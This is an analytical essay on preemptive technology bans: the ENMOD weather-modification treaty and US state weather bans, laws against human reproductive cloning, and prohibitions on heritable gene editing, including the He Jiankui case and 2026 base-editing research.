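Each party to the convention promises not to use environmental modification techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" for military or other hostile purposes to damage another party. Countries outside the convention get no protection from it. The convention defines such a technique as any way of changing the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes".

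The negotiators explained the threshold in Understandings that accompany the treaty but are not part of it. "Widespread" means covering an area of several hundred square kilometres. "Long-lasting" means lasting for months, or about a season. "Severe" means causing serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural or economic resources, or other assets. Because the treaty joins the three words with "or", an attack has to meet only one condition. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions uses similar words to protect the environment in war, but joins them with "and", and its drafters took "long-term" to mean a decade or more.

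A separate article protects peaceful use. Parties have a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of information about it, and those that can must contribute to scientific cooperation. A government can therefore seed clouds for its farmers and learn most of what it would need to seed them over an enemy. ENMOD regulates only what a state does with the technique, which avoids the problem Davies had raised of telling military research from peaceful research.

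A party that suspects a violation can call for a committee of experts, which must meet within a month of the request. The committee reports on the facts but may not vote on matters of substance. The party can also complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The treaty does not provide for routine inspections. MacDonald had thought other countries could detect at least the larger violations, because instruments might pick up the silver from a small cloud-seeding experiment about 100 kilometres away.

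### Would Popeye have broken the treaty?

If ENMOD had been in force in 1967 and every country involved had joined, cloud seeding would clearly have counted as an environmental modification technique, since it deliberately manipulates a natural process and the Understandings mention changes in clouds and precipitation. The purpose was plainly military. Most of the rain fell on Laos, whose government had agreed to attacks on the trail, but Jarose points out that the damage need not occur on the victim's own territory. American crews also dropped 1,115 cartridges over North Vietnam in 1967 and 1968.

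The area affected was probably large enough to count as "widespread". Soyster told the senators that continuous seeding in ideal conditions could merge clouds into a storm some 20 miles across. A single storm of that size, covering about 800 square kilometres, would have qualified. Most of the seeded storms must have been smaller, but the crews worked across whole drainage basins for months at a time.

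The Understandings do not settle whether the effects of seeding should be counted storm by storm or added together. Seeding a cloud normally had an effect for half an hour, and for six hours at most. But the campaign ran through the rainy season each year, and its purpose was to keep the roads impassable beyond the normal season, so the combined effect could have been "long-lasting".

Severity is the weakest part of the case. Military planners expected no significant danger to life, partly because the few people in the area lived in houses on stilts and nearly all owned boats. Adding two inches of rain to 21 does not seem like serious disruption, although a washed-out river crossing might count as damage to an economic asset.

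The text also seems to cover Popeye for a simpler reason. The negotiators agreed that all the phenomena on their list, including changes in precipitation, would cause or could reasonably be expected to cause widespread, long-lasting or severe harm when a state produced them for hostile purposes. The Dutch delegate, van der Zee, took this to mean that using the listed phenomena to do damage was "always" prohibited. He had looked for hostile acts that would remain legal and found only trivial ones, such as making or clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border. The Pentagon had wanted the threshold so that it could keep making rain for tactical purposes, but a government's private hopes carry little weight against a text it negotiated with others.

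Had the treaty been in force during the Vietnam War, a violation would have been hard to prove. Jarose stresses that a state breaks the treaty only if damage occurs, and the Pentagon could not show that its own programme had worked. North Vietnam would have had to prove to the Security Council that American cloud seeding, and not the monsoon, had washed out its roads. The United States could then have vetoed any response.

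### A treaty that few states use

ENMOD has 78 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Britain. The biological weapons convention, on which it was closely modelled, had 183 parties in 2020. France never joined ENMOD, and Iraq signed without ratifying. Vöneky suggests that some governments may have stayed out because they saw the techniques as science fiction, or as a concern only for the most technically advanced states.

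The parties to ENMOD have held only two review conferences. The first, in 1984, did not clarify which techniques the treaty covers. The second took place in 1992, after Iraqi forces had set fire to oil wells and polluted the sea during the Gulf War. Argentina called this a clear-cut example of what ENMOD prohibited, or would have prohibited if Iraq had been a party. The lawyer Laura Edgerton disagreed, arguing that Iraq had not deliberately manipulated natural processes, because it was not trying to change the climate.

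The 1992 conference concluded that hostile use of herbicides, which American forces had sprayed over large parts of Vietnam, would violate the treaty if it upset the ecological balance of a region. The delegates relied on an answer that the American negotiator, Martin, had given to a British question in 1976. They did not settle the argument about fire. Only 32 of the 55 parties attended, although the General Assembly later confirmed the result. In 2013 the UN Secretary-General asked whether the parties wanted a third conference. Fewer than ten said yes, so it did not take place.

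Critics have dismissed ENMOD almost from the start. Jozef Goldblat, a Polish diplomat, argued that no rational army would want most of the effects on the negotiators' list, because it could not confine them to the enemy. More limited techniques that an army might use fell below the treaty's threshold. In 2019 the legal scholar Emily Crawford called the treaty a "proverbial 'toothless tiger'" with no practical value. If these critics are right, the ban applied to techniques that were not feasible and didn't cover much of what governments could already do.

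Jarose replies that the critics have misread the list. The negotiators chose examples so extreme that they would always be illegal, and never meant them to mark the outer limit of the ban. Martin explained this to delegates who had asked for more realistic examples. He said the treaty left out side effects of ordinary fighting, such as bomb craters and vehicle exhaust. On this account, the ban depends on whether a state damages the environment deliberately or incidentally, not on how advanced the method is. Jarose also shows that some later critics cited one another in a chain that leads back to Goldblat.

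Jarose's best evidence is the herbicide decision. Spraying plants from an aircraft is about as simple as crop dusting, and it sets off no earthquake or storm. Canada's delegate observed in 1992 that some states thought the treaty covered herbicides but otherwise only exotic future technologies, which makes little sense. The history also gives the critics some support, since the two superpowers dropped burning and flooding from the Soviet list and the preamble refers to "new means of warfare". The parties disagreed in 1992 about simple methods other than herbicides, and they have not met since. Jarose's interpretation is more coherent, but governments have not agreed to it.

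Jarose argues that if Russia deliberately destroyed the Kakhovka Dam in Ukraine, it probably violated the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), since both countries are parties and the damage spread over about 7,300 square kilometres. She accepts that Russia could veto any complaint in the Security Council, but thinks other governments could still use the treaty to put diplomatic pressure on a violator.

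ENMOD has lasted for nearly half a century, but its central promise remains untested because nobody has had weapons such as artificial hurricanes to give up. This doesn't settle whether the treaty helped to prevent such weapons. The disputes that did arise concerned fire, poison and floodwater, which armies already knew how to use.

### State laws against weather modification

Several American states have recently banned weather modification. Tennessee passed a law in 2024 against releasing substances into the air to change the temperature, the weather or the strength of sunlight. Florida made such releases a felony in 2025, punishable by up to five years in prison and fines of up to $100,000. Louisiana adopted a ban the same year.

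These laws apply to the peaceful activities that ENMOD protects. They cover cloud seeding, which other states use to increase rain and snow, and solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space. Florida repealed its licensing system for weather modification when it introduced the ban.

Some of the support came from people who believe in "chemtrails", the theory that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals secretly sprayed on the population. There is no evidence of this. The trails are mostly ice, which forms when water vapour from the engines freezes in cold air. Florida nevertheless requires its public airports to report aircraft fitted with weather-modification equipment, and invites residents to report suspected violations.

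MacDonald and St. Amand disagreed over what scientists might learn to do, and research could in principle show which of them was right. There is no comparable test for the belief behind a ban on secret spraying. Aircraft will go on leaving trails over Florida on cold, humid days, and believers can take each one as a sign that somebody is breaking the law.

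## Did the bans on cloning people work?

Lawmakers who banned human cloning had more evidence that it might be possible than those who banned artificial hurricanes, because scientists in Scotland had already cloned a sheep. More than thirty countries soon outlawed human reproductive cloning, and nearly thirty years later there is no verified case of a cloned person. The laws may be part of the reason, but cloning a child would also be dangerous, and few people seem to want to do it.

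### How nuclear transfer works

Almost every cell in an animal's body contains a complete set of its genes, but an udder cell has switched off the ones it doesn't need. An egg contains substances that can switch them back on. In nuclear transfer, a scientist replaces an egg's chromosomes with the nucleus of a body cell, hoping the egg will develop as if a sperm had fertilised it.

Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997) described in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* how they did this with udder cells from a six-year-old ewe. They starved the cells for five days to stop them growing. An egg copies its DNA when it starts to develop, so if the donor cell had already copied its own, the embryo would have had damaged chromosomes or too many of them. The team put each cell into an emptied egg and used electrical pulses to fuse the two and start development. They kept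 most of the embryos in the tied-off oviducts of live sheep for six days, then transferred the survivors to surrogate mothers.

Of 277 fused pairs, 29 grew into embryos suitable for transfer. The team placed these in 13 ewes, one became pregnant, and Dolly was born on 5 July 1996. Many politicians and reporters thought the other 276 attempts had produced dead or deformed lambs. Macintosh, an American law professor, points out in her 2013 book *Human Cloning* that most of the failures never became embryos and that the only pregnancy from an adult cell produced a healthy lamb. She is right about Dolly, but the same experiment also used cells from an embryo and a fetus. Across all three kinds of cell, 62 per cent of the fetuses died, compared with about 6 per cent after natural mating, and one lamb died within minutes of birth.

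### The claim that cloning was impossible

Twelve years before the team announced Dolly, the embryologists McGrath and Solter (1984) concluded in *Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development* that "the cloning of mammals by simple nuclear transfer is biologically impossible". They had moved nuclei from mouse embryos of various ages into fertilised eggs whose own nuclei they had removed. When the nucleus came from another one-cell embryo, more than 90 per cent of the eggs developed into blastocysts, which are balls of about a hundred cells. Nuclei from two-cell embryos could also support some development, but those from four-cell and older embryos could not.

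McGrath and Solter's experiment was sound, but their conclusion that cloning was impossible went far beyond it. Kind and Schnieke, two members of the team that made Dolly, explain in *Cloning Mammals* that the pair used fertilised eggs because unfertilised mouse eggs were too fragile. Unfertilised eggs later proved much better at resetting a nucleus, and mice proved to be one of the harder species to clone. Unfertilised sheep eggs are tougher, and Steen Willadsen had already used them to clone three lambs from eight-cell embryos. The lambs were born a few months before the mouse paper came out and were a counterexample to its conclusion, but he did not publish the work until 1986.

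The feasibility dispute continued after Dolly. Several prominent scientists dismissed the 1997 paper as a fraud, perhaps remembering a 1981 mouse-cloning claim that investigators had found to be false. Others suggested that a stray fetal cell from the pregnant donor had contaminated the culture. The argument lasted 17 months, until 23 July 1998, when Nature published a DNA test matching Dolly to the udder cells and a report from Hawaii of a mouse cloned from an adult cell.

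Before this evidence appeared, President Clinton had sent Congress a bill to ban reproductive cloning, and nineteen European states had signed a treaty against it on the day it opened for signature. Even if these governments accepted that Dolly was a clone, their measures were preemptive, because nobody had cloned any primate from an adult cell, let alone a person.

### Temporary and permanent bans

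Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission about three months to study the question. In *Recommendations of the Commission*, from its 1997 report, the members agreed that trying to clone a child would be wrong for the time being because the child would face unacceptable physical risks. They did not agree on the wider moral questions, so they proposed a law that would expire after three to five years, with an official review of the science and ethics before then. They also wanted the law to exempt animal cloning and the copying of human cells and DNA, which raised different issues.

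In *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* on 9 June 1997, Clinton proposed a ban that Congress would reconsider after five years. The campaign group RAFI, later renamed ETC Group, called this a "placebo ban" and warned that it would expire at about the time commercial cloning began. Congress never passed the bill, but that fear now looks exaggerated. A ban passed in 1997 would have come up for renewal in 2002, and Congress would have had good reason to renew it, because *Don't Clone Humans* (2001) had warned that at best a few per cent of cloned animal embryos survived to birth.

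European governments chose a permanent ban. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any attempt to create a human being with the same nuclear genes as another, living or dead. It mentions medical and psychological problems but relies mainly on human dignity, so making cloning safer would not weaken its main argument. It has no expiry date, although a state can withdraw by giving notice.

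The protocol does not define "human being". When the Netherlands signed, it declared that the term meant someone who had been born, which would leave research cloning outside the protocol. The parent convention separately forbids creating embryos for research, but the Netherlands has ratified neither treaty. According to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025), 24 states had ratified the protocol by November 2025, most recently Turkey in 2017. France, Italy and Sweden had signed but not ratified it. Britain and Germany had not signed, but both ban reproductive cloning under their own laws, so the list of parties understates how widely it is illegal.

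Britain's law shows that a new technique can fall outside an old definition. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 allowed a regulator to license work on embryos, and the government assumed that the regulator could stop reproductive cloning by refusing licences. But the Act described an embryo as the product of fertilisation, which cloning by nuclear transfer does not involve. The ProLife Alliance, which opposed cloning, challenged the government in court. On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed that the Act did not apply to cloned embryos, which left both research cloning and reproductive cloning unregulated.

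Ministers introduced a bill six days later, each house passed it in a single day, and it became law on 4 December. The Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001) explains that placing in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation became a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The health minister told Parliament that the Court of Appeal had overturned the High Court's ruling in January 2002 (Cooper, *Cloned embryos*). Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, reports that the House of Lords later upheld that decision. The regulator could therefore have refused licences all along, and research cloning returned to the licensing system.

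US states adopted very different rules. In 2015, The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* counted seven states that banned all human cloning and ten that banned reproductive cloning but allowed research cloning. More than half the states had no law on human cloning.

### Why Congress and the United Nations failed

Most members of Congress wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but they could not agree about research cloning. In 1998 Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ten-year ban on placing a cloned embryo in a womb, with a fine of $1 million, but her bill protected research. Representative Dave Weldon wanted to ban the creation of any cloned embryo. The House passed his bill by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a bill similar to Feinstein's by 204 votes to 213.

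Opponents called bills like Feinstein's "clone-and-kill" laws, because a scientist who made a cloned embryo could only freeze or destroy it. People who think an embryo has a right to life would consider such a law worse than none. Supporters of the research objected to Weldon's bill because it would have stopped work that might lead to treatments. Each side therefore had reason to prefer no law to the other side's law. Waiting also carried little risk, because nobody could yet clone a child. In 2001 Representative Brian Kerns tried to avoid the conflict with a bill that banned cloning only when someone intended to start a pregnancy and didn't address what should happen to other embryos, but it did not become law either.

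The Food and Drug Administration partly filled the gap. In 1998 it wrote to hospital and university ethics boards, saying that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, which it would refuse while serious safety questions remained. Macintosh counts this as a federal prohibition. The New Atlantis, a journal that opposes all human cloning, stresses that no statute forbids it and that the agency did nothing further after sending the letter.

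The proposed United Nations treaty failed because of the same disagreement. Talks began on a ban on reproductive cloning alone, but some governments insisted on banning research cloning too. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. It calls on states to outlaw human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", so a government that allows research cloning can argue that its rules are compatible. The declaration won the votes of 84 countries, fewer than half of the members. Britain, India and South Korea voted against it.

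Opponents of research cloning could reasonably say that it was hard to separate from reproductive cloning in practice. A laboratory that learns to grow cloned human embryos has completed the first half of reproductive cloning, so the embryo is what legislators working on AI would now call a precursor trait. Nearly everyone opposed reproductive cloning, but adding research cloning to the ban turned the debate into a dispute about the status of embryos. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, quoted in BioEdge's *Cloning Ban Unconstitutional, Says California Academic*, blames abortion politics for the spread of cloning bans. In Congress, however, abortion politics seems to have prevented a ban on reproductive cloning that might otherwise have passed.

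### Do the bans rest on a mistake?

Macintosh argues in her book that people mistakenly think of clones as copies of a person, manufactured objects, impostors or the dead brought back to life. She traces all four ideas to psychological essentialism, the intuition that living things have a hidden essence that makes them what they are. People with this intuition would think that copying a person's genes also copies the person.

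A clone would be born as a baby, perhaps decades after the person who supplied the cell. The child would grow in a different womb, have a different upbringing and usually inherit a small amount of DNA from the egg donor. Identical twins have more in common than a clone and the cell donor would, and they are still two people. Macintosh concludes that the bans violate reproductive and scientific freedom, and would prefer to rely largely on education and counselling.

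Some of the official language supports Macintosh's account. Clinton said his bill would affirm each person's "God-given individuality" and guard against the temptation "to replicate ourselves", which suggests that a clone would lack individuality. But the Council of Europe's protocol acknowledges that identical twins occur naturally, and objects to deliberately creating a genetic double because this treats the child as an instrument. That objection may be wrong, but it does not assume that a clone is a copy. The American commission based its case for a temporary ban on the physical danger, which Macintosh accepts was a legitimate concern. Her argument is therefore strongest against permanent bans and gives little reason to have allowed cloning in 1997.

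In a later article, *Human Reproductive Cloning, Heritable Genome Editing, and the Future of Novel Reproductive Technologies*, Macintosh (2024) asks why American legislators had been quicker to ban cloning than heritable gene editing. Cloning is asexual, and people wrongly associate it with copying, whereas an edited embryo still has two genetic parents. Cloning also became linked to stem cell research that destroyed embryos, but by the time gene editing arrived, scientists could make similar stem cells without embryos. She predicts that legislators would not ban editing to correct serious single-gene diseases, but would strongly oppose techniques that destroy many embryos.

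Her comparison works better for the United States than for Europe. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998* records that the convention European governments opened for signature in April 1997 already prohibited genetic changes intended to pass to descendants. The protocol on cloning came nine months later, so European governments did not need the idea of a copy to ban heritable gene editing. In the United States, Congress has also stopped regulators from considering trials of edited embryos, which reduces the need for a separate ban.

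### Why are there no cloned children?

Clonaid, an organisation whose members believe in UFOs, claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby. Nobody has verified the claim, and *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*, the opening chapter of a book on the ethics of cloning, finds no reliable report of a cloned child. Someone may have cloned a child in secret, but a clinic that succeeded would have a strong commercial reason to prove it.

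Scientists have come closer in the laboratory. In 2013 a team in Oregon led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov cloned human embryos and obtained stem cells from them. About a fifth of the embryos became blastocysts, according to The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*. Other researchers have since used cloned human embryos to test a form of gene editing. Macintosh's *Enhanced Beings* reports that the editing corrected a blood-disease mutation in more than 20 per cent of the embryonic cells they examined. In 2018 scientists in China announced the birth of cloned macaques, and a 2020 study found healthy clones with no sign of abnormal development. But nobody has shown that a cloned human embryo can become a healthy child.

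The law alone cannot explain why nobody has openly tried to bridge that gap. Oregon had no law on cloning in 2013, and no federal statute prevented anyone from placing one of Mitalipov's embryos in a womb. The Food and Drug Administration would have objected, and a doctor might have lost their career, but these are weaker barriers than a ten-year prison sentence. Kind and Schnieke say that no scientist working in the field ever considered cloning a person, but some people outside it did. *Don't Clone Humans* was a reply to a fertility specialist and a reproductive physiologist who had just announced that they would clone babies within a year. Most countries had no ban at the time, yet no birth of a cloned baby has been verified.

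Danger is a better explanation, at least for the early years. The New Atlantis reports that in 2010 only about 1 to 3 per cent of transferred cloned animal embryos led to live births. Among studies of cloned cattle, the median rate of birth defects was 44 per cent, although in mice and pigs it was typically 10 per cent or less. Before the Chinese success, Mitalipov's team had placed 67 cloned monkey embryos in ten females. Five became pregnant, but only one fetus developed a detectable heartbeat, and it died after 81 days.

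Macintosh is more hopeful, putting the birth rate for transferred cloned cattle embryos at 9 to 20 per cent, compared with nearly 40 per cent for ordinary IVF. In 2007 one of Dolly's creators cloned four more sheep from the same stock of cells, and one in five transferred embryos produced a lamb. Cibelli reports in *Is a Clone Really Born at Age Zero?* that all four were still alive at the age of eight. Despite this progress, most cloned cattle fetuses still miscarry after the seventh week, when few IVF fetuses do. Women carrying cloned children might face the same late miscarriages.

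A clinic would also need many eggs. If a fifth of cloned human embryos became blastocysts and Dolly's rate held after that, one birth would take about 145 eggs. At the rate of the 2007 sheep, it would take about 25. Both estimates assume that cloning would work as well in people as in sheep, and nobody knows whether it would. Kind and Schnieke report that researchers at Harvard spent two years and $100,000 on local advertising and found only one woman willing to donate eggs for stem cell research. Without paid donors, getting even 25 eggs could be a serious obstacle.

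The demand for cloned children is harder to judge, because nobody can measure how many people would want one while the procedure is dangerous and often illegal. The usual example is an infertile person who wants a genetically related child, though Levy and Lotz argue in *Reproductive cloning and a (kind of) genetic fallacy* that people give the genetic link too much weight. A couple who both carry the gene for Tay-Sachs disease could avoid having a child with the disease by cloning one of themselves, but they could also use a donor or test their embryos. Sperm and egg donation covers many other cases. But companies already clone racehorses and offer to clone pet dogs, so some people will pay for a genetic double of an animal they value.

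These explanations are also connected. The clinics best equipped to make cloning safer are the most likely to obey a ban, so the law may have helped keep the procedure dangerous. The danger kept demand low and made the law easy to obey. Danger was probably the main reason no one was cloned before 2018, because it would have stopped responsible doctors even where cloning was legal and made success unlikely for irresponsible ones. The cloned macaques weaken that explanation for the years since, but they do not show that the procedure is safe enough for people.

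The laws will face a harder test if that changes. Robertson (2000) argued in *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases Be Prohibited* that society should allow some uses once research on animals and human embryos gave reasonable assurance that cloning would produce healthy children. The American commission's sunset clause would have required legislators to consider that argument at regular intervals. The European protocol lets each government decide when, if ever, to reconsider the question.

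## What happened to the bans on heritable gene editing once the tools arrived?

Nobody has verifiably cloned a person, but in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. European governments had agreed to prohibit heritable gene editing in 1997, before anyone had the tools to do it. Several companies now hope to do it legally, so these bans face commercial pressure that the bans on human cloning and weather warfare have mostly not faced.

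### Article 13

The European ban is Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, which opened for signature in April 1997. It allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to "introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) describes the fears behind the article, above all that somebody would produce individuals or groups with chosen characteristics. A doctor who corrected a cystic fibrosis mutation in an embryo would also break the ban, because the child could pass the correction on.

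The drafters treated gene therapy on eggs and sperm as hypothetical, and CRISPR, which made precise editing practical, appeared some fifteen years later. The drafters still anticipated two difficulties, laboratory research and the side effects of medical treatment. Scientists may alter eggs and sperm in the laboratory, with an ethics body's approval, if nobody uses them to have a child. Doctors may also give cancer patients radiotherapy or chemotherapy that damages their eggs or sperm as a side effect, because the article forbids only deliberate changes.

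The convention came into force in 1999, and 29 countries had ratified it by 2022 (Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022)). Germany and Britain stayed out but ban heritable gene editing under their own laws, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*. The convention has no expiry date but provides for re-examination, and a committee began reviewing Article 13 in November 2020. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) records that the conditions for changing the article "were not met". The committee only clarified the text, confirming that researchers may edit embryos to learn about disease as long as nobody uses them for procreation.

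### How CRISPR and base editing work

CRISPR uses a guide molecule to lead an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, where the enzyme cuts both strands. The cell then repairs the break, and scientists try to make it copy a corrected sequence during the repair. Early human embryos are bad at this kind of repair. In 2020, Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University found that about half the breaks stayed unrepaired, and that cells then lost one or both arms of the chromosome (Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News). Egli called the consequences "absolutely catastrophic" (Zimmer 2026, The New York Times).

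Base editing, which David Liu and colleagues at Harvard introduced in 2016, changes a single letter of DNA and cuts only one of the two strands. Embryos repair such a cut much more reliably than a cut through both strands. But the guide RNA can still lead the editor to other places in the genome that resemble the target, and an edit there might disable a gene the child needs.

The other main hazard is mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells end up with different DNA. By the day after fertilisation, the egg has copied its chromosomes before dividing, so it contains four copies of each gene instead of two. If the editing tool changes only some of the four, the daughter cells can inherit different versions. A clinic cannot reliably detect this before pregnancy because it can safely remove only a few cells for testing, usually from the embryo's outer layer rather than from the inner cells that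 form the fetus.

### What national laws prohibit

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), the fullest survey of the law, covered 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. No country allowed anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Seventy had clear policies against it, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025). That left as many as 36 countries for a company seeking permissive rules to consider, although some of those had partial bans.

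Governments agreed much less about editing embryos in the laboratory. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* reports that 11 countries explicitly permitted it, 23 prohibited it (four with exceptions), 56 had no policy and six had unclear policies. Zou and colleagues add that South Africa's May 2024 guidelines took a more encouraging tone towards heritable editing than other countries have.

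The bans work in different ways. France treats heritable editing as a serious crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* (Liu, 2020). Britain relies on licensing, backed by a maximum sentence of ten years. Its 1990 Act, whose definition of an embryo caused trouble over cloning, does not mention gene editing by name. The regulator has licensed a research project that edits human embryos, but the scientists must destroy the embryos within 14 days and may not transfer them to a womb.

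The United States has no statute against heritable editing. Anyone who wants to test it on patients needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration, but for about a decade Congress has added a clause to the annual spending bill that stops the agency from considering such proposals. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* explains that this makes it effectively illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The clause, often called the Aderholt Amendment, also blocks mitochondrial donation, a treatment meant to prevent a different group of inherited diseases. A separate provision bars federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos, but laboratories in most states can edit embryos with private money.

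The Aderholt Amendment has to be renewed every year, so it works like a one-year sunset clause. It also depends on the FDA's authority over drugs. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, has asked what the "drug" would be when a clinic edits an embryo, since the procedure does not clearly fit the definition in American law (Foong, in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*). If a court agreed with a company that there was no drug, the amendment might have nothing to block.

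### He Jiankui

He Jiankui recruited couples in which the father had HIV and the mother did not. He used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV infect cells, and transferred edited embryos to the womb. He announced the birth of twins just before an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong. Foong also mentions a third edited embryo.

The day after the announcement, more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning the work. The embryos had been healthy, and doctors had other ways to protect the children from HIV. The editing therefore exposed the twins to the risk of unintended edits, which they could pass to their own children, for very little medical benefit. Liu adds that the procedure was opaque and that nobody knows whether the parents gave properly informed consent.

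China already prohibited what He Jiankui did. Its rules on assisted reproduction banned manipulating the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction, and Zou and colleagues say he blatantly violated guidelines on embryo research issued in 2003. But the guidelines specified no criminal charge or sentence, so prosecutors used Article 336 of the criminal law, which punishes practising medicine without a licence. Neither he nor his two co-defendants had one. That charge would have been much harder to bring against a licensed doctor who had done the same thing.

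On 30 December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. One colleague received two years and a fine of 1 million yuan, and the other received 18 months with two years' probation and a fine of 500,000 yuan. Liu thought the penalties were light because Chinese law treats a sentence of three years or less as suitable for a minor crime.

The Chinese government then wrote a more specific ban. In May 2020 it added an article on research with human genes and embryos to the Civil Code, and in December it created a crime of illegally editing or cloning embryos, which covers implanting them in a person or an animal. It also strengthened ethical review, because the committee at He Jiankui's institution had failed to follow the rules and the regional committees above it only gave advice.

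The case suggests that a guideline without a stated penalty may not stop a determined scientist. It is weaker evidence that a ban cannot, although it is often cited as proof of that. The authorities learned of the births because He Jiankui announced them, so a scientist who kept quiet might never have been prosecuted. Punishment could not undo the edits. He Jiankui says the children are healthy, but nobody has independently verified this. Since his release, he has returned to gene editing without government support.

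It is harder to say whether the prosecution deterred others. Nobody else has openly produced an edited child since, but widespread condemnation and the poor results of CRISPR in embryos gave scientists good reasons to hold back anyway. The need for official approval did stop the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov, who rejected the consensus but was willing to ask permission. He announced that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness and argued that parents should decide, but Zou and colleagues report that he had not gone ahead because the authorities had not approved it.

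### The argument over a moratorium

In 2019 Eric Lander, the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Zhang Feng, and other scientists called in Nature for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. They still supported editing embryos in the laboratory and somatic editing, which treats patients by editing cells that do not pass DNA to their children.

Many of those who preferred another approach also thought it was too early to start. The organisers of the 2018 summit said the risks were too great for clinical trials, but wanted to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards them. An international commission followed this approach in 2020 with a report on how a country might approve a few uses that met strict criteria. *Reactions to the National Academies/Royal Society Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing* collected the views of some three dozen experts on it. Shoukhrat Mitalipov,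 who had led the work on cloned human embryos in Oregon, was more enthusiastic. He and his colleagues argued that heritable editing had great potential. *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) examined whether an international moratorium was practical, and compared it with binding law and with a consensus that adapts as knowledge grows.

The two camps disagreed about whether a published pathway or a moratorium should come first. A pathway sets out what scientists must prove, which gives them a reason to wait and makes it easier to recognise someone who has skipped a step. But publishing one means assuming that they will eventually be allowed to proceed, whereas a moratorium lets governments decide that later. A voluntary moratorium would not have stopped He Jiankui, who had already ignored his own country's rules.

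In May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy revived the proposal, calling for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Bruce Levine, a former president of ISCT, said that scientists lacked the tools to make it safe and would not have them for at least ten years. The organisations also wanted stronger national bans, no funding or academic credit for researchers who went ahead, and limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials.

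These organisations represent people who develop somatic treatments. They have expert knowledge of the risks, but they also have an interest in the outcome, and they said openly that a scandal over edited children could damage trust in their own therapies. That interest does not make the safety evidence wrong, but it is a reason to be more careful with David Barrett's claim that there was "no compelling medical need", because Barrett runs the American society, whose members develop the alternatives.

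The three organisations repeated their position in November 2025, after reports that companies wanted to commercialise heritable editing. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, they said no one should proceed without safety data from several generations of monkeys or other primates, robust governance and a compelling medical reason. The statement adds that ethical concerns would remain even if these conditions were met. Macaques take about four years to reach breeding age, so following even two generations of descendants would take most of the ten years. The organisations still call it a ten-year moratorium, but their conditions could keep the ban in place for much longer.

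### The 2026 embryo experiments

In June 2026 Egli's team published the most detailed test so far of base editing in human embryos, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The team targeted PCSK9, a gene linked to high cholesterol, and two genes whose alteration can ease sickle cell disease. They chose these genes because they were already well studied, not to treat anyone, and they started no pregnancies.

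The team injected the editor as a protein to target PCSK9. Of the 77 cells they examined, 61 per cent had the change in both copies of the gene, 23 per cent in one and 16 per cent in neither. Eight of 25 embryos developed for several days, to the stages at which clinics might use them. When the team instead injected RNA instructions for making the editor, all 19 embryos stopped growing within the first few cell divisions.

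Base editing appeared to damage the chromosomes much less than CRISPR did. The team found about two dozen breaks at the target sites in 23 cells from CRISPR-treated embryos, while the two target chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells from base-edited embryos. But seven of the nine embryos checked for mosaicism at PCSK9 were mosaic. The guide for the sickle cell genes also led the editor to 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites, and at the worst of these it altered about 37 per cent of the DNA read. The PCSK9 guide was far more accurate, with one wrong site edited less than 1 per cent of the time, so choosing guides carefully might prevent many of the edits at wrong sites.

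The June paper reported no large deletions. When Nature published the study in September, AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reported that some had occurred, though much less often than with CRISPR. The June analysis had not ruled them out. It found none at PCSK9 in 124 samples, but by a standard statistical rule that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4 per cent. The uncertainty was greater than this because the samples came from only 40 embryos. An embryo has more than 100 cells when a clinic transfers it, so even a rare error could affect one of them.

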